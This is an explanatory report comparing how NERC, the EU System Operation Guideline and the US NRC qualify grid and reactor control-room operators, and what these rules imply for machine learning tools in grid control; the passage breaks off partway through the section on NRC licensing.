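# Certifying grid operators and licensing reactor operators: NERC, European and NRC rules compared, and what they imply for machine learning in grid control

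## Control rooms, operators and the three sets of rules

Transmission grids and nuclear reactors both have control rooms, where a few people monitor instruments and operate the equipment day and night. They must qualify before working at the controls unsupervised, but the form of the qualification depends on the industry and the continent. A North American grid operator passes an examination run by a continental standards body and can take the certificate to another employer. In the European Union, the company that runs the grid certifies its own staff. An American reactor operator holds a federal license for one named plant.

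All of these arrangements were developed around machines whose designers could write down in advance what they would do. Grid companies are starting to consider machine learning for their control rooms, but it does not fit that description well. The nuclear industry has the strictest operator rules of the three, so it is a natural place to look for an example. How much of its approach would suit grid control depends on operators' daily work, how quickly things go wrong, and which decisions machines already make without them.

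### Keeping a grid in balance

A system operator monitors and directs a transmission grid, the high-voltage network between power stations and local distribution, in real time. Much of the work concerns frequency and voltage. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, nominally 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. It is nearly the same everywhere on an interconnected grid, and it shows whether generation matches consumption. Because the wires store almost no energy, when a large power station disconnects, the turbines still running make up the gap from their own momentum, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, more power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, and the shortage grows.

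Operators keep generation in reserve in case grid frequency falls. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), known as the System Operation Guideline, sets the binding EU rules and divides these reserves by task. Frequency containment reserves halt the fall, frequency restoration reserves return the frequency to its nominal value, and replacement reserves restore or support the restoration reserves in case of further imbalances.

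Voltage is more local. It drops at the far end of a heavily loaded line and rises on a lightly loaded one, so operators manage it place by place. For example, when demand falls late on a mild evening and the voltage in a district starts to rise, the operator typically switches off a bank of capacitors (devices that raise voltage) and checks that the reading has settled.

Operators also have to plan for equipment failures that have not happened yet. Under the N-1 criterion, as the European Commission defines it, the elements still running after a contingency (the loss of a line, a transformer or a generator) must be able to handle the new situation without breaching security limits. Suppose two parallel lines feed a city, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts and each carrying 600. Neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other has to carry 1,200. The operator must therefore either reduce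 the combined flow to 1,000 beforehand or have a remedy ready that will work in time. North American standards also require operators to prepare for the loss of single elements.

The Commission derives a scale of system states from this. The grid is in the normal state if it is within limits now and would stay within them after any contingency on a standing list, taking available remedies into account. In the alert state it is still within limits, but those remedies could not handle at least one listed contingency, so an operator can have a serious problem even when every meter reading is normal. The grid enters the emergency state when it breaches a limit. The remaining states are blackout and restoration.

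The most severe emergency action is load shedding. If reserves and changes at power stations cannot relieve an overload or a shortage, the operator orders local distribution companies to cut off customers in a few districts so that the rest of the grid keeps running.

### Running a reactor

A power reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. When each fission leads on average to exactly one more, the chain reaction holds steady. Reactivity measures the departure from that balance, and power rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. Control rods absorb neutrons, which lowers reactivity. In pressurized-water reactors, the most common type, boron dissolved in the cooling water does the same.

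The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the operator's job in terms of this physics. eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987) defines "controls" as apparatus whose manipulation directly affects a reactor's reactivity or power level. An operator is a person licensed to manipulate these controls, and a senior operator may also direct the licensed work of others. The eCFR is the government's online edition of the regulation, and the text used here is current to 16 July 2026.

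The core loses reactivity as its fuel is used up, so operators routinely dilute the boron in the coolant by adding a measured quantity of plain water and watching the power respond. The standard retraining program in Part 55 includes "boration or dilution during power operation" among its yearly tasks.

In an emergency, a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, a problem with no counterpart on the grid. A trip, in which all the control rods go in at once, ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments left by fission go on decaying. Just after a trip, they give off something like 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full thermal power. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, this is about 200 megawatts, and an hour later it is still around 40. If nothing carries this decay heat away, it will wreck the fuel, as happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania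 in 1979.

Under the same program, crews rehearse every year for the loss of feedwater, an emergency in which the steam generators lose the water that carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor normally trips by itself. The operator confirms that the rods are in, checks that the emergency feedwater pumps have started, starts them by hand if they have not, and follows a written procedure until heat removal is stable.

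A reactor crew in doubt can usually shut down the reactor and keep cooling it, but grid operators have no equivalent option, because shutting down the grid would cause the blackout they are there to prevent. Any proposal to borrow nuclear practice for the grid has to account for this difference, which makes an automatic move to a safe condition much easier to build into a reactor's systems than into a grid's.

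### What the machines already do

Automation does most of this work for both kinds of operator, and it falls into three types that relate to the operator in quite different ways.

Automatic protection acts without a person when a measured quantity crosses a limit, because people are too slow. A relay on a transmission line detects a short circuit and opens the circuit breakers, typically in about a tenth of a second. A reactor's protection system drops the control rods if, for example, coolant pressure falls too low. Grid faults must be cleared within the critical fault clearing time, which the European Commission defines as the longest fault duration for which the system remains stable.

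Closed-loop control measures, decides and acts continuously, again without anyone approving each step. The main example on the grid is automatic generation control, which adjusts the output of selected power stations every few seconds. It works from a number called the area control error. In the Commission's notation:

ACE = ΔP + K·Δf

ΔP is the power an area is exchanging with its neighbors minus the power it had scheduled. Δf is the deviation of the frequency from nominal. K, in megawatts per hertz, reflects how strongly the area's own generators and loads respond to that deviation. Suppose an area with a K of 1,000 planned to export 500 megawatts but is exporting 450, and the frequency is 49.98 hertz instead of 50. Its error is −50 plus 1,000 × (−0.02), or −70 megawatts, so the controller raises generation to close the gap. If the shortage is instead in a neighboring country, this area's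 generators respond to the same frequency by exporting an extra 20 megawatts. ΔP is then +20, the frequency term is −20, and the error is zero. The formula therefore assigns the correction only to the area that caused the imbalance. North American grids use an equation of the same form.

Decision support gives a person information or recommendations, and the person decides and acts. In contingency analysis, for example, a computer simulates the loss of each element on the contingency list and reports which losses would cause overloads. The operator then decides what to do about them, if anything.

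Whether a program counts as decision support or closed-loop control depends mainly on how people connect it and little on its code. A program that works out the cheapest way to relieve an overloaded line is decision support as long as an operator reads its proposal and sends the instructions. If its output goes straight to the power stations, the same program is closed-loop control. It falls awkwardly between the two if an operator formally approves each proposal but has ten seconds to do it and no independent way of checking.

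Nearly all the protection and control equipment described so far runs on fixed logic. An engineer sets a relay to trip when the current exceeds a certain value for a certain time. Another engineer can read that setting, test the relay just above and below it, and know what the relay will do next year. Contingency analysis is far more complicated, but it also solves equations that somebody chose and wrote down.

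With machine learning, developers choose a general mathematical form and a large set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs match the examples well enough. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and usually nobody can read it off the numbers afterwards. A model trained on past contingency studies might predict overloads much faster than a full simulation could. It might also be badly wrong about a network layout that was missing from its examples, and give no sign of it. This is not a matter of randomness, since a trained model that its owner leaves unchanged can return the same answer to the same input every time, just as a relay does. The difficulty lies in testing. There is no written threshold to test on either side of, so engineers have to sample the model's behavior and argue that the sample is good enough, and retraining the model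 can reopen the argument. (Conventional software has bugs too, of course, and large programs of any kind defeat exhaustive testing. But a bug is a departure from a specification, and for a learned model the specification is often little more than the examples.)

### Who makes the rules

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act is the legal basis for grid reliability standards in the United States. Congress added it in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to some 50 million people in the northeastern states and Ontario. The section has an independent organization write the standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves or sends back. FERC gave the writing role to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006. Utilities and other grid companies must follow approved standards and can be fined for breaking them. Canadian authorities apply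 NERC standards under their own laws. NERC also runs the System Operator Certification Program, whose stated purpose is to give employers a workforce that meets minimum qualifications.

The European arrangement has more layers. The European Commission adopted the System Operation Guideline in August 2017, and as an EU regulation it applies directly in the member states. It remains in force, in a consolidated version of 15 March 2021. Most of its duties fall on the transmission system operators, or TSOs, the companies that run the high-voltage grids. The Commission said it included training and certification partly so that every TSO in the Union would apply the same minimum standards, building on what the better ones already did. National regulators supervise the TSOs. ACER, the EU agency in which those regulators cooperate, decides when they cannot agree on common terms or methods, but it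 does not examine anyone. Regional coordination centres, which the 2017 text still calls regional security coordinators, analyze several TSOs' grids together and send them recommendations. Under that text, each TSO decides whether to follow a recommendation and stays responsible for the security of its own area.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 provides for federal licenses for both nuclear plants and individual operators, and a single body, the NRC, has issued both since it took over the regulation of civilian reactors in 1975. Many provisions of Part 55, including the conditions attached to every license, carry possible criminal penalties for individuals who willfully violate them. The grid rules do not reach individuals in this way, and when a grid company breaks a NERC standard, the company is fined.

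### The three regimes side by side

The NERC entries below come mainly from NERC's summary of its program, and the NRC entries come mainly from the eCFR text of Part 55. The European entries follow Article 61 of the System Operation Guideline.

| | NERC certification | EU System Operation Guideline | NRC operator license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | NERC | The operator's own TSO | The NRC, though the plant's owner may write and grade the written examination with NRC approval |
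| What the qualification covers | One of four categories of grid work, with any employer | Real-time operation tasks at that TSO | Specified controls at a named facility |
| How long it lasts | Three years, renewable through continuing education | A period the TSO sets, up to five years, which it may extend | Six years, or until the operator leaves the employer or no longer needs the license |
| Who can revoke it | NERC | The TSO, as issuer | The NRC |

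The NRC column is the most likely to change soon. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 called for a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations, and slides from the NRC's February panel discussion, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), listed a revised Part 55 among the results. The agency then expected to publish its proposal around 22 April, but that date slipped. As of 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 14 September for the proposal and 31 March 2027 for the final rule. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reported on 11 September that the NRC had proposed the package, which included more flexibility in licensing control-room staff among many other changes, and that the public would have 30 days to comment once it appeared in the Federal Register.

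The revision was probably still a proposal in early October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a different measure, on reusing test data from government demonstration reactors, as the first major reactor rule change to become final under the order. Part 55 also no longer covers every kind of plant. It applies only to facilities licensed under Parts 50, 52 and 54 of the NRC's regulations. The newer Part 53, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance records as final on 30 March 2026, has its own operator provisions.

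## How NERC certifies grid operators in North America

A North American grid company must staff its real-time control desks with operators who hold a valid NERC certificate. This requirement is in NERC's mandatory reliability standard PER-003-2, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, which FERC approved in November 2018. Operators are responsible for earning the certificate and keeping it valid.

Canadian provinces adopt the standard on their own schedules. NERC gives 1 April 2020 as the date it became mandatory in British Columbia. Alberta has its own version, AESO's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, which relies on the same NERC certificates but does not take effect until 1 July 2029. (AESO, the Alberta Electric System Operator, runs the province's grid.)

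### Which desks need a certified operator

PER-003-2 applies to companies that perform any of three functions. A reliability coordinator oversees a wide area, usually containing several companies' grids. A balancing authority keeps generation matched to consumption in its own area, using the area control error. A transmission operator runs lines, transformers and voltage equipment. NERC uses "transmission operator" for the company and "system operator" for the person at its desk. Some organizations perform all three functions, including PJM, which coordinates the grid across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia.

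Each function calls for different knowledge, so NERC sets separate areas of competency for each kind of desk and accepts different certificates there:

| Desk | Areas of competency | Certificates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | All those listed below, plus interconnection reliability operations and coordination | Reliability |
| Transmission operator | Transmission operations; emergency preparedness and operations; system operations; protection and control; voltage and reactive | Reliability; balancing, interchange and transmission; transmission |
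| Balancing authority | Resource and demand balancing; emergency preparedness and operations; system operations; interchange scheduling and coordination | Reliability; balancing, interchange and transmission; balancing and interchange |

("Reactive" refers to reactive power, the part of an alternating-current flow that does no net work but strongly affects voltage. Interchange is the power that neighboring areas have agreed to exchange.)

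An operator who holds only the balancing and interchange certificate cannot take over the transmission desk. The combined certificate covers the balancing and transmission desks but not a reliability coordinator's, and the reliability certificate covers all three.

For an audit, the company produces a list of its real-time positions, a list of the operators assigned to them, each operator's certificate or certificate number with its expiration date, and the schedules or logs that show who worked when. It must keep this evidence for three years or for the time since its last audit, whichever is longer. NERC grades violations from lower to severe, but PER-003-2 uses only the severe grade, so failing to staff a position with a properly certified operator is a severe violation even if nothing goes wrong during the shift.

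Auditors check certificates and rosters. They can confirm that a certified person was at the desk at 3 a.m. without learning how well that person worked.

### Working under a certified operator

A footnote to PER-003-2 lets trainees practice on the real desk before they are certified. They may perform any reliability-related task of a position under the direct supervision of a certified operator "stationed at that operating position". The certified operator has "ultimate responsibility" for how the trainee performs the task.

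When a trainee opens a circuit breaker to take a line out of service, a certified operator must be at the same desk, close enough to see a mistake coming and stop it. Supervising from down the hall or by telephone is not enough. If the trainee opens the wrong breaker anyway, the certified operator is responsible, but any penalty for breaking the standard falls on the company.

The standard does not define direct supervision further. It sets no time limit and no maximum number of trainees per supervisor, so a company could in principle keep an uncertified person working this way for years, as long as a certified colleague was always at the desk too. The footnote covers only people, and PER-003-2 has no similar provision for software that performs one of the same tasks.

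### The examination

NERC offers an examination for each of the four certificates and bases the content on a job analysis. According to NERC, a working group of specialists from all regions of North America surveys certified operators about their work, and the results become a content outline for each examination. Certified operators then develop the questions with the help of psychometric consultants, who specialize in test measurement, and link the questions to tasks in the outline. The outlines on NERC's *One-Stop Shop (System Operators Certification and Credential Maintenance Program)* in April 2025 dated from June 2023.

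A survey of this kind keeps the examination close to the work operators share and tends to exclude tasks that only a few perform. If two control rooms began using a new kind of forecasting software, it would have little effect on the results of a continent-wide job analysis, and questions about it would probably appear only after its use became common.

The four examinations are multiple-choice tests taken on a computer. The details vary, but each has more than a hundred questions, lasts up to about three hours, and requires candidates to answer roughly three-quarters of the scored questions correctly to pass.

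The examination does not cover the employer's own network or console software, which would be difficult because candidates in Manitoba and Florida take the same examination. Candidates may be asked what happens to voltage when demand falls late in the evening, but not which capacitor bank to switch at which substation. There is also no simulator session, so no examiner watches them find the right screen and act on it while other alarms are coming in.

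NERC publishes examination statistics, and the April 2025 page lists a file of them, but the more widely circulated pass rates are second-hand. The exam-preparation site nercexam.web.app lists rates of about 60 percent for the reliability examination, about 65 percent for transmission and 27.8 percent for balancing and interchange. It attributes the last figure partly to interchange being abstract and rarely seen directly by operators, and partly to the arithmetic of the area control error.

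These pass rates should be treated with caution because a preparation site has an interest in making the test look hard. The 27.8 percent figure is also what 5 passes in 18 attempts would give, and if the group was close to that size, two or three candidates could have changed the rate substantially. The rates for the other two examinations are more believable, and if they are roughly right, at least a third of attempts fail.

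The Personnel Certification Governance Committee, a standing body of people from the industry, sets policy for the program. According to draft minutes in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), the board appointed five members in February for terms ending in December 2027. They work for PJM, Manitoba Hydro, the utility AEP, the Texas cooperative Pedernales Electric and the Florida reliability organization FRCC. The chair, Michael Hoke, is a principal trainer at PJM. No employer examines its own staff for the NERC certificate, but employers collectively have a large say in what it requires. That probably makes the test more realistic, and it also means that some committee members work for organizations that would find it inconvenient if many more candidates failed.

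### Keeping the certificate

Each three-year renewal has long required 200 hours of continuing education for the reliability certificate, 160 for the combined one and 140 for each of the other two. Each operator on a reliability coordinator's staff therefore needs about 67 hours a year, or about eight working days. At least 30 hours of the three-year total must cover NERC standards, and at least 30 must involve simulation. NERC approves the training providers and reviews their courses individually, and the providers report the hours each operator has earned.

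The simulation hours partly make up for the lack of a simulator in the examination. But they count as training, so an operator can keep the NERC certificate for a whole career without having to pass a simulator test.

If an operator reaches the expiration date without enough hours, NERC suspends the certificate and gives the operator up to a year to make up the shortfall. During the suspension, the employer cannot count the operator as certified. Under the footnote, even a suspended operator with twenty years' experience has the same standing as a new trainee and may work only with a certified colleague at the desk. An operator who does not make up the hours within the year loses the certificate and must pass the examination again to regain it.

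NERC is about to change the program's administrative software, the System Operator Certification and Continuing Education Database. Candidates use it to register and pay for examinations, operators to track their hours and renew, and training providers to submit courses. Hoke and Curley (2025), in *NERC and Personnel Certification Governance Committee Outreach*, said that a version from a new vendor would start in October 2026. By July the date was 5 November, according to NERC (2026), which named the vendor as ACGI, a supplier of membership-management software. Hoke (2026), in *DTS Update*, gave the same date in September, so in early October the launch was a month away.

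Hoke listed 26 October to 4 November as a blackout period for examinations and course submissions during the changeover. Providers normally have 60 days to report the hours from a course, but NERC asked them to enter hours from courses delivered between 22 August and 6 September by 21 October, before the blackout. The old database will stay readable for 90 days. The notices include no change to the examinations or the number of hours.

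### What each company teaches its own staff

A newly certified operator knows how grids behave and what the standards require, but may never have seen the particular network they will operate. Employers must provide the remaining training under a separate NERC standard, PER-005-2 (*Operations Personnel Training*), in effect since 2016. Its stated purpose is that people who perform or support real-time operations receive training "using a systematic approach". In training, this means basing lessons on the tasks of the job, then checking whether the lessons worked.

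The company lists its own real-time reliability tasks, using a method it has defined and documented, and reviews the list every calendar year. It then designs and delivers training for those tasks and evaluates the program annually. It must also verify, at least once, that each operator can perform each of their assigned tasks. When it adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that the affected operators can perform it.

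In the capacitor bank example, the NERC examination tests whether the operator understands why switching off the bank lowers the voltage. PER-005 training covers which banks the operator's company has, how they appear on its screens, which procedure applies and whom to call if a switch fails to respond. If the company replaces the software that displays the banks, and the change alters a task on its list, the six-month verification period starts. A cautious company would train everyone before the new software went live, but the verification rule does not require this.

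PER-005 also requires some companies to give their operators emergency training on a simulator or other technology that reproduces the behavior of the grid. The requirement applies to companies that control facilities whose limits protect a wide area from instability or cascading outages. The standard sets no passing score for these exercises, so each company decides what counts as adequate performance, just as it decides how to verify the ordinary tasks.

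Local training therefore varies much more than the certificate does. Every task on a company's list requires training and verification, so a long and careful list creates more work, while a company with a short list can comply with little training. An auditor who checks whether the company followed its documented method may not notice which tasks the method missed. Once the company has verified that an operator can perform a task, the standard does not require it to verify that person again unless the task changes.

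Some regions add their own requirements to the NERC examination and the company's program. PJM runs its own certification, with a separate transmission examination that it was updating in September 2026, and Hoke reminded its members that operators may keep the PJM credential by retesting. Some operators in PJM's territory may therefore have to pass both the NERC and PJM examinations and meet the requirements of their employer's task list.

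PER-005, the training standard, also covers some staff whom PER-003, the certification standard, does not. Some companies own transmission lines without being the registered transmission operator for them, and a few of these have control-room staff who can act independently to operate the equipment. NERC requires these staff to be trained on the company's own tasks but does not require them to pass the certification examination.

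## How European transmission operators train and certify their own staff

A European TSO trains operators on its own network and decides when they know enough to work alone. Articles 58 to 63 of the System Operation Guideline govern both jobs and give no outside body a part in the examination. North American rules divide the two jobs between the employer and NERC.

ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, covered operator training and certification in Article 30 of an earlier draft, the *Network Code for Operational Security*. According to ENTSO-E's *System Operations*, the Commission, ACER and ENTSO-E agreed in 2015 to merge that draft with two others, on operational planning and on frequency control. The resulting Guideline entered into force in September 2017 and gave each TSO 18 months, until March 2019, to adopt its training programs and a certification process.

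### What operators must learn

The European Commission requires training programs for employees in charge of real-time operation, those who plan operations in advance, and those in charge of balancing. Only the real-time staff need a certificate.

Their program has 13 required components. They include the network's equipment, power engineering, and operation in every system state, including restoration after a blackout. They also cover the EU electricity market and the network codes, the safety of people and equipment, and behavioral skills "with particular focus on stress management". Planning staff must cover at least six of the 13 components. Balancing staff must cover at least three: the TSO's own systems and processes, the market, and the codes.

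NERC requires staff at real-time balancing desks to be certified, but a European TSO must certify its balancing staff only if they are also in charge of real-time operation. The training articles do not list which desks count as real-time, so each TSO must decide. If planners use a machine learning forecast to prepare the next day's operation, the TSO must train them in its planning tools, but they do not need a certificate to use those tools.

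### The simulator and the desk

Real-time staff train both on the job and offline. On the job, an experienced operator supervises the trainee. NERC's standard puts the supervisor at the same operating position as the trainee, while the Guideline leaves the details of supervision to the TSO. On-the-job trainers must have worked as certified operators. The TSO keeps a register of these trainers and reviews their ability to teach when deciding whether to extend their certificates.

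Offline training takes place in a simulated control room. The simulator needs a model of the TSO's own network and data from at least its observability area, meaning the parts of neighboring and local grids that the TSO monitors because events there affect its own security. The model must be detailed enough to reproduce problems that involve several TSOs.

This rules out some simple simulators. Suppose a TSO's simulator represents the neighboring country as a fixed import of 800 megawatts. If a real line inside that country fails, power shifts onto other routes and may overload a line on the TSO's side of the border. The simulated import stays at 800 megawatts, so trainees never see the overload coming or practice the phone call that would help relieve it.

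Training scenarios must draw on both real and simulated grid conditions. Where relevant, they must also include the roles of other TSOs, local distribution companies and large grid users, either simulated or filled by their own staff.

All TSOs must provide simulator training of this kind, while PER-005-2 requires it only of some North American companies. But NERC sets a minimum number of simulation hours for each renewal, and the Guideline does not. The Guideline requires the program to state how often training takes place but lets the TSO choose the frequency, so one TSO could give its operators two simulator days a year and another ten.

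A training coordinator at each TSO designs, monitors and updates the training programs. The coordinator also decides how to select trainees, what training they need before certification, how to certify them and how to extend their certificates. The articles do not require anyone independent of the coordinator to check whether the training and the test are demanding enough.

### Who decides that an operator is ready

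To be certified, a trainee must complete the training within the time set in the program and pass a formal assessment. A representative nominated by the TSO then certifies the trainee for particular tasks. Until then, the trainee may not work unsupervised in the control room.

The assessment can be oral, written, practical or any combination of these, so a TSO may certify candidates after an interview without testing them in a simulated storm. The phrase "pre-defined success criteria" in Article 61 comes directly after "practical assessment" and may apply only to that. Even if it does, a TSO that relies on interviews must define the level of competence it expects.

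The Guideline fixes the outline of the system and leaves most of the measurements to the company:

| | What the Guideline fixes | What each TSO decides |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 13 components for real-time staff | Hours, depth and frequency |
| Simulator | A simulated control room with a detailed network model | Number of days and choice of scenarios |
| Assessment | A formal assessment must take place | Its form, the level of competence and any pass mark |
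| Examiner | A representative of the TSO | Which person, and how independent |
| Validity | No more than five years before an extension | The period and the criteria for extending it |

One TSO could set a written exam and a day of simulator exercises, fail anyone who leaves an overload uncorrected for too long, and repeat the whole assessment every three years. Another could hold a one-hour interview, issue a five-year certificate, and extend it for everyone who has attended the regular courses and worked enough shifts. Both would appear to comply, since Article 61 expressly allows a TSO to take continuous training and practical experience into account when it extends a certificate.

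The article also does not limit the number of extensions, so an operator at the second company could work a whole career having passed only one interview. NERC certificate holders likewise pass one examination and then renew through continuing education, but everyone who takes a given NERC examination faces the same standard, and NERC counts the hours of continuing education.

The national regulator can ask a TSO for the scope and details of its training programs and for copies of its certification examination records, which the TSO must keep. The Guideline gives the regulator no role in setting questions, grading answers or attending assessments. A regulator could object to a weak program, but it would have no common European pass mark to cite. The record of an oral assessment might also be too brief to show how well the candidate did.

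There are good reasons to let the company examine its own staff. It can test them on its own screens, with its own procedures and on a model of the network they will run, none of which NERC can do in an examination for a whole continent. It also suffers directly if it certifies someone who cannot do the job. The main worry is that a company short of staff has a reason to pass a marginal candidate, because its control room needs people every night of the year.

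It would be hard to tell from test results whether this happens, because TSOs use different tests. Pass rates of 95 percent at one company and 70 percent at another would be little evidence of which had the better operators. The training rules probably achieve the Commission's aim of common minimum standards for content and procedure, but each company sets its own minimum for ability.

### Training with the neighbors

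European grids are closely connected, so a TSO's operators have to work with people trained by other companies. The September 2003 blackout in Italy began when a line in Switzerland failed. About ten minutes later, the Swiss coordination center telephoned its Italian counterpart and asked it to reduce imports. The Italians reduced them, but not by enough, and a second Swiss line failed.

Several of the training rules concern work with other TSOs. Neighboring TSOs communicate in English unless they agree on another language, and each must train its operators to speak the chosen language well enough. Two TSOs that both work in German, for example, could agree to use German. Initial training must also cover how to prepare and carry out remedial actions jointly with other TSOs in every system state.

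Each transmission system operator (TSO) must hold regular training sessions with its neighbors. Neighboring TSOs agree on how often to hold them and what to cover, but each TSO must join at least one session a year with other TSOs on managing shared problems in real time. How often neighbors train together depends partly on whether alternating-current (AC) or direct-current (DC) lines connect their grids. When an AC line fails, its power shifts automatically to parallel lines, and the disturbance can cross a border immediately. Operators or control systems set the flow on a DC line, which usually gives them more control over what reaches the neighboring grid.

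TSOs must also exchange operating experience, including through visits between control-room staff. These rules give operators in different countries some common practice but no common examination. An operator can take part in a joint exercise every year, but the employer alone decides whether the performance counts toward certification.

### Keeping training up to date

A TSO must review its training programs at least annually or after significant system changes. It must update them for changes in operating conditions, market rules and the network, with "particular focus on new technologies".

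A TSO reviewing its training program this year would have good reason to spend more simulator time on voltage problems. According to ENTSO-E's *91st System Operations Committee Meeting* (2026), these were the focus of incident investigations in 2024 and 2025, the year of the Iberian blackout. The committee approved a permanent working group on voltage in June 2026.

The training articles do not define "new technologies". Batteries and solar inverters clearly qualify, and a machine learning tool in the control room seems to as well. Even if it did not, it would still fall under the training component on the systems and processes operators use at work, so a TSO that gives its operators a machine learning forecast of the next day's overloads has to teach them to use it.

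The TSO decides what that teaching involves. It could give a short lesson on the menus and color codes, or it could run simulator exercises in which the forecast is wrong, to see whether operators notice or show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. The exercises would be much more useful, but the Guideline does not require them.

The European rules don't set a deadline tied to a new tool, whereas PER-005-2 allows six months to verify operators on a changed task. A European TSO that installs new software just after its yearly review might not revisit its training program for almost a year, unless it treats the software as a significant system change. The TSO also decides whether operators certified before the change need another assessment.

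Outsiders may have trouble finding out what a particular TSO does about AI tools. The TSO must give details of its training programs to the national regulator on request, but the training articles do not require it to publish them.

Two other duties could bring new material into the programs. Under Article 55 of the Guideline, as reproduced in ACER's *Amended SO Regulation* (2025), each TSO must check every year whether its network operation tools are still appropriate. Under Article 56, it must use the results of relevant operational tests in operator training and certification. But these tests concern grid equipment and users' facilities, so a TSO could change its forecasting software without producing any such results.

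### Certifying the staff of regional centres

Staff of regional coordination centres (RCCs), which each work across several TSOs' grids, fall under separate rules. A 2019 EU regulation on the electricity market made the RCCs responsible for training and certifying their own staff. ENTSO-E developed a common method for this, which ACER issued in May 2022 as the *Regional Coordination Centre Training and Certification of Staff Methodology*.

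Much of the certification method for regional coordination centres (RCCs) follows Article 61. Each RCC certifies its own operators through oral, written or practical assessments and decides what level of competence they need. A certificate lasts up to five years, and the RCC chooses the criteria for extending it. The certification process does not have to refer to any official national or international standard.

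However, it covers a wider range of staff than the Guideline does. An "RCC operator" is anyone who carries out any of the centre's legal tasks other than training and certification. Much of an RCC's work consists of planning studies, so a person who coordinates planned outages there needs a certificate. A person who plans outages at a TSO may not need one, even though the TSO switches the lines.

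The method also includes a small common examination standard. RCCs must create joint training modules at least for the processes they operate at a pan-European level. Each module ends in an assessment with success criteria set in advance. RCCs may hold the assessment together or separately, but its requirements must be the same everywhere, and operators must pass it as part of their certification. Articles 58 to 63 contain no comparable requirement for TSO operators. The method shows that European grid bodies can agree on a shared test when their staff run the same process, while each employer still issues its own certificates.

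RCCs and TSOs must also set up working groups to define common training modules for their staff, and the groups must revise these modules at least once a year. Each RCC remains responsible for certification.

When an RCC plans to take on a new task, it must update its training program and train and certify enough operators. ACER tells the centres to plan so that they can do this before the task goes live, a stricter sequence than TSOs must follow for new tools. But the rule concerns new tasks. If an RCC starts using machine learning for a task it already performs, the duty that most clearly applies is to update its training material "as soon as possible" when operating conditions change, with a particular focus on new technologies.

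The RCCs had until May 2024 to implement the method for tasks already in operation and until May 2026 to train and certify enough operators for those tasks. Before implementing it, they could keep their existing practices, which ACER acknowledged "might be to not have a certification process in place". Some RCC operators may therefore have been analyzing the grids of several countries without a certificate, years after the Guideline required one for a TSO's real-time operators.

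### What the 2025 proposal would change

The amendments to the System Operation Guideline that ACER recommended in March 2025 do not change the wording of the training rules, Articles 58 to 63, which the Commission adopted in 2017. These articles still use the old name "regional security coordinators", although Article 64 refers to a "regional coordination centre".

The amendments were a by-product of another project. ACER's *Recommendation 01 2025 Demand Response Network Code* (2025) proposed EU rules for demand response, in which consumers change their electricity use to help the grid, usually for payment. Those rules would affect three existing regulations, including the Guideline. ACER's *Reasons for the proposed amendments to the System Operation Regulation* (2025) explains the changes to the Guideline, which mostly concern data exchange, technical requirements for consumers' equipment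 and limits on reserves connected to local networks. None of the reasons concerns operator training. (The document does discuss an "Article 58" and an "Article 59", but these belong to the proposed demand response code.)

Adopting a new code on demand response would still affect what operators study, because the Guideline requires TSOs to update their training when market rules change. Operators would probably need to learn which consumers they could call on and what data those consumers had to send.

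The Commission must review the proposal and begin making it law. According to ACER's *New network code demand response will further advance energy transition* (2025), the rules become binding once the member states adopt them. *From fragmentation to coordination*, a later analysis from CIGRE, the international association of power-grid engineers, describes formal adoption as still pending.

A broader revision, which ENTSO-E calls SO GL 2.0, is at an earlier stage. ENTSO-E's *90th System Operations Committee Meeting* (2026) records plans for a stakeholder workshop in May, where ENTSO-E, ACER and the EU DSO Entity, which represents local distribution companies, were to present their views. ENTSO-E planned to send ACER a second version of its paper in June, and the three organizations met on 16 June. The minutes of the April and June committee meetings do not mention training in connection with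 the revision. Even so, any change to how TSOs certify their operators is more likely to come from this revision than from the demand response package, because the revision reopens the Guideline itself.

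## How the NRC licenses reactor operators

An American company that runs a reactor trains its own operators, as a European TSO does, and usually writes their examination too. But the NRC approves the questions, sends its own examiners to watch each candidate work, and decides whether to issue the license required to operate the controls.

Section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to set uniform conditions for licensing operators and to determine their qualifications, as the agency's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 55, Operators' Licenses* (2025) explains. A company's license to run a plant therefore does not cover its operators.

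The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that the operators had trained on a simulator that was not programmed to reproduce the conditions they faced. Section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 then required the NRC to set simulator training requirements for license applicants and for retraining licensed operators. The NRC issued Part 55 in its present form in 1987.

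### Becoming a candidate

An equipment operator at a pressurized-water plant, who opens valves and checks pumps outside the control room, needs a license to work at the controls and cannot apply for one alone. According to the eCFR text of Part 55, the company that will employ the candidate must ask the NRC in writing to give the examination. The company must also certify that it needs another operator and that the candidate has finished its training.

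A physician examines the candidate, and the company certifies the result to the NRC. The candidate must not have health problems likely to cause errors that endanger the public. Someone who falls short of the standard may still get a license with conditions, such as having to wear glasses on duty. Operators repeat the examination every two years. If an operator develops a permanent health problem that would make them fail it, the company must tell the NRC within 30 days of learning of the diagnosis.

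Part 55 sets no minimum for schooling or experience. Companies generally follow industry guidelines, which call for operators to have a high-school diploma and several years of power-plant work. A senior operator usually needs either a technical degree or time as a licensed operator.

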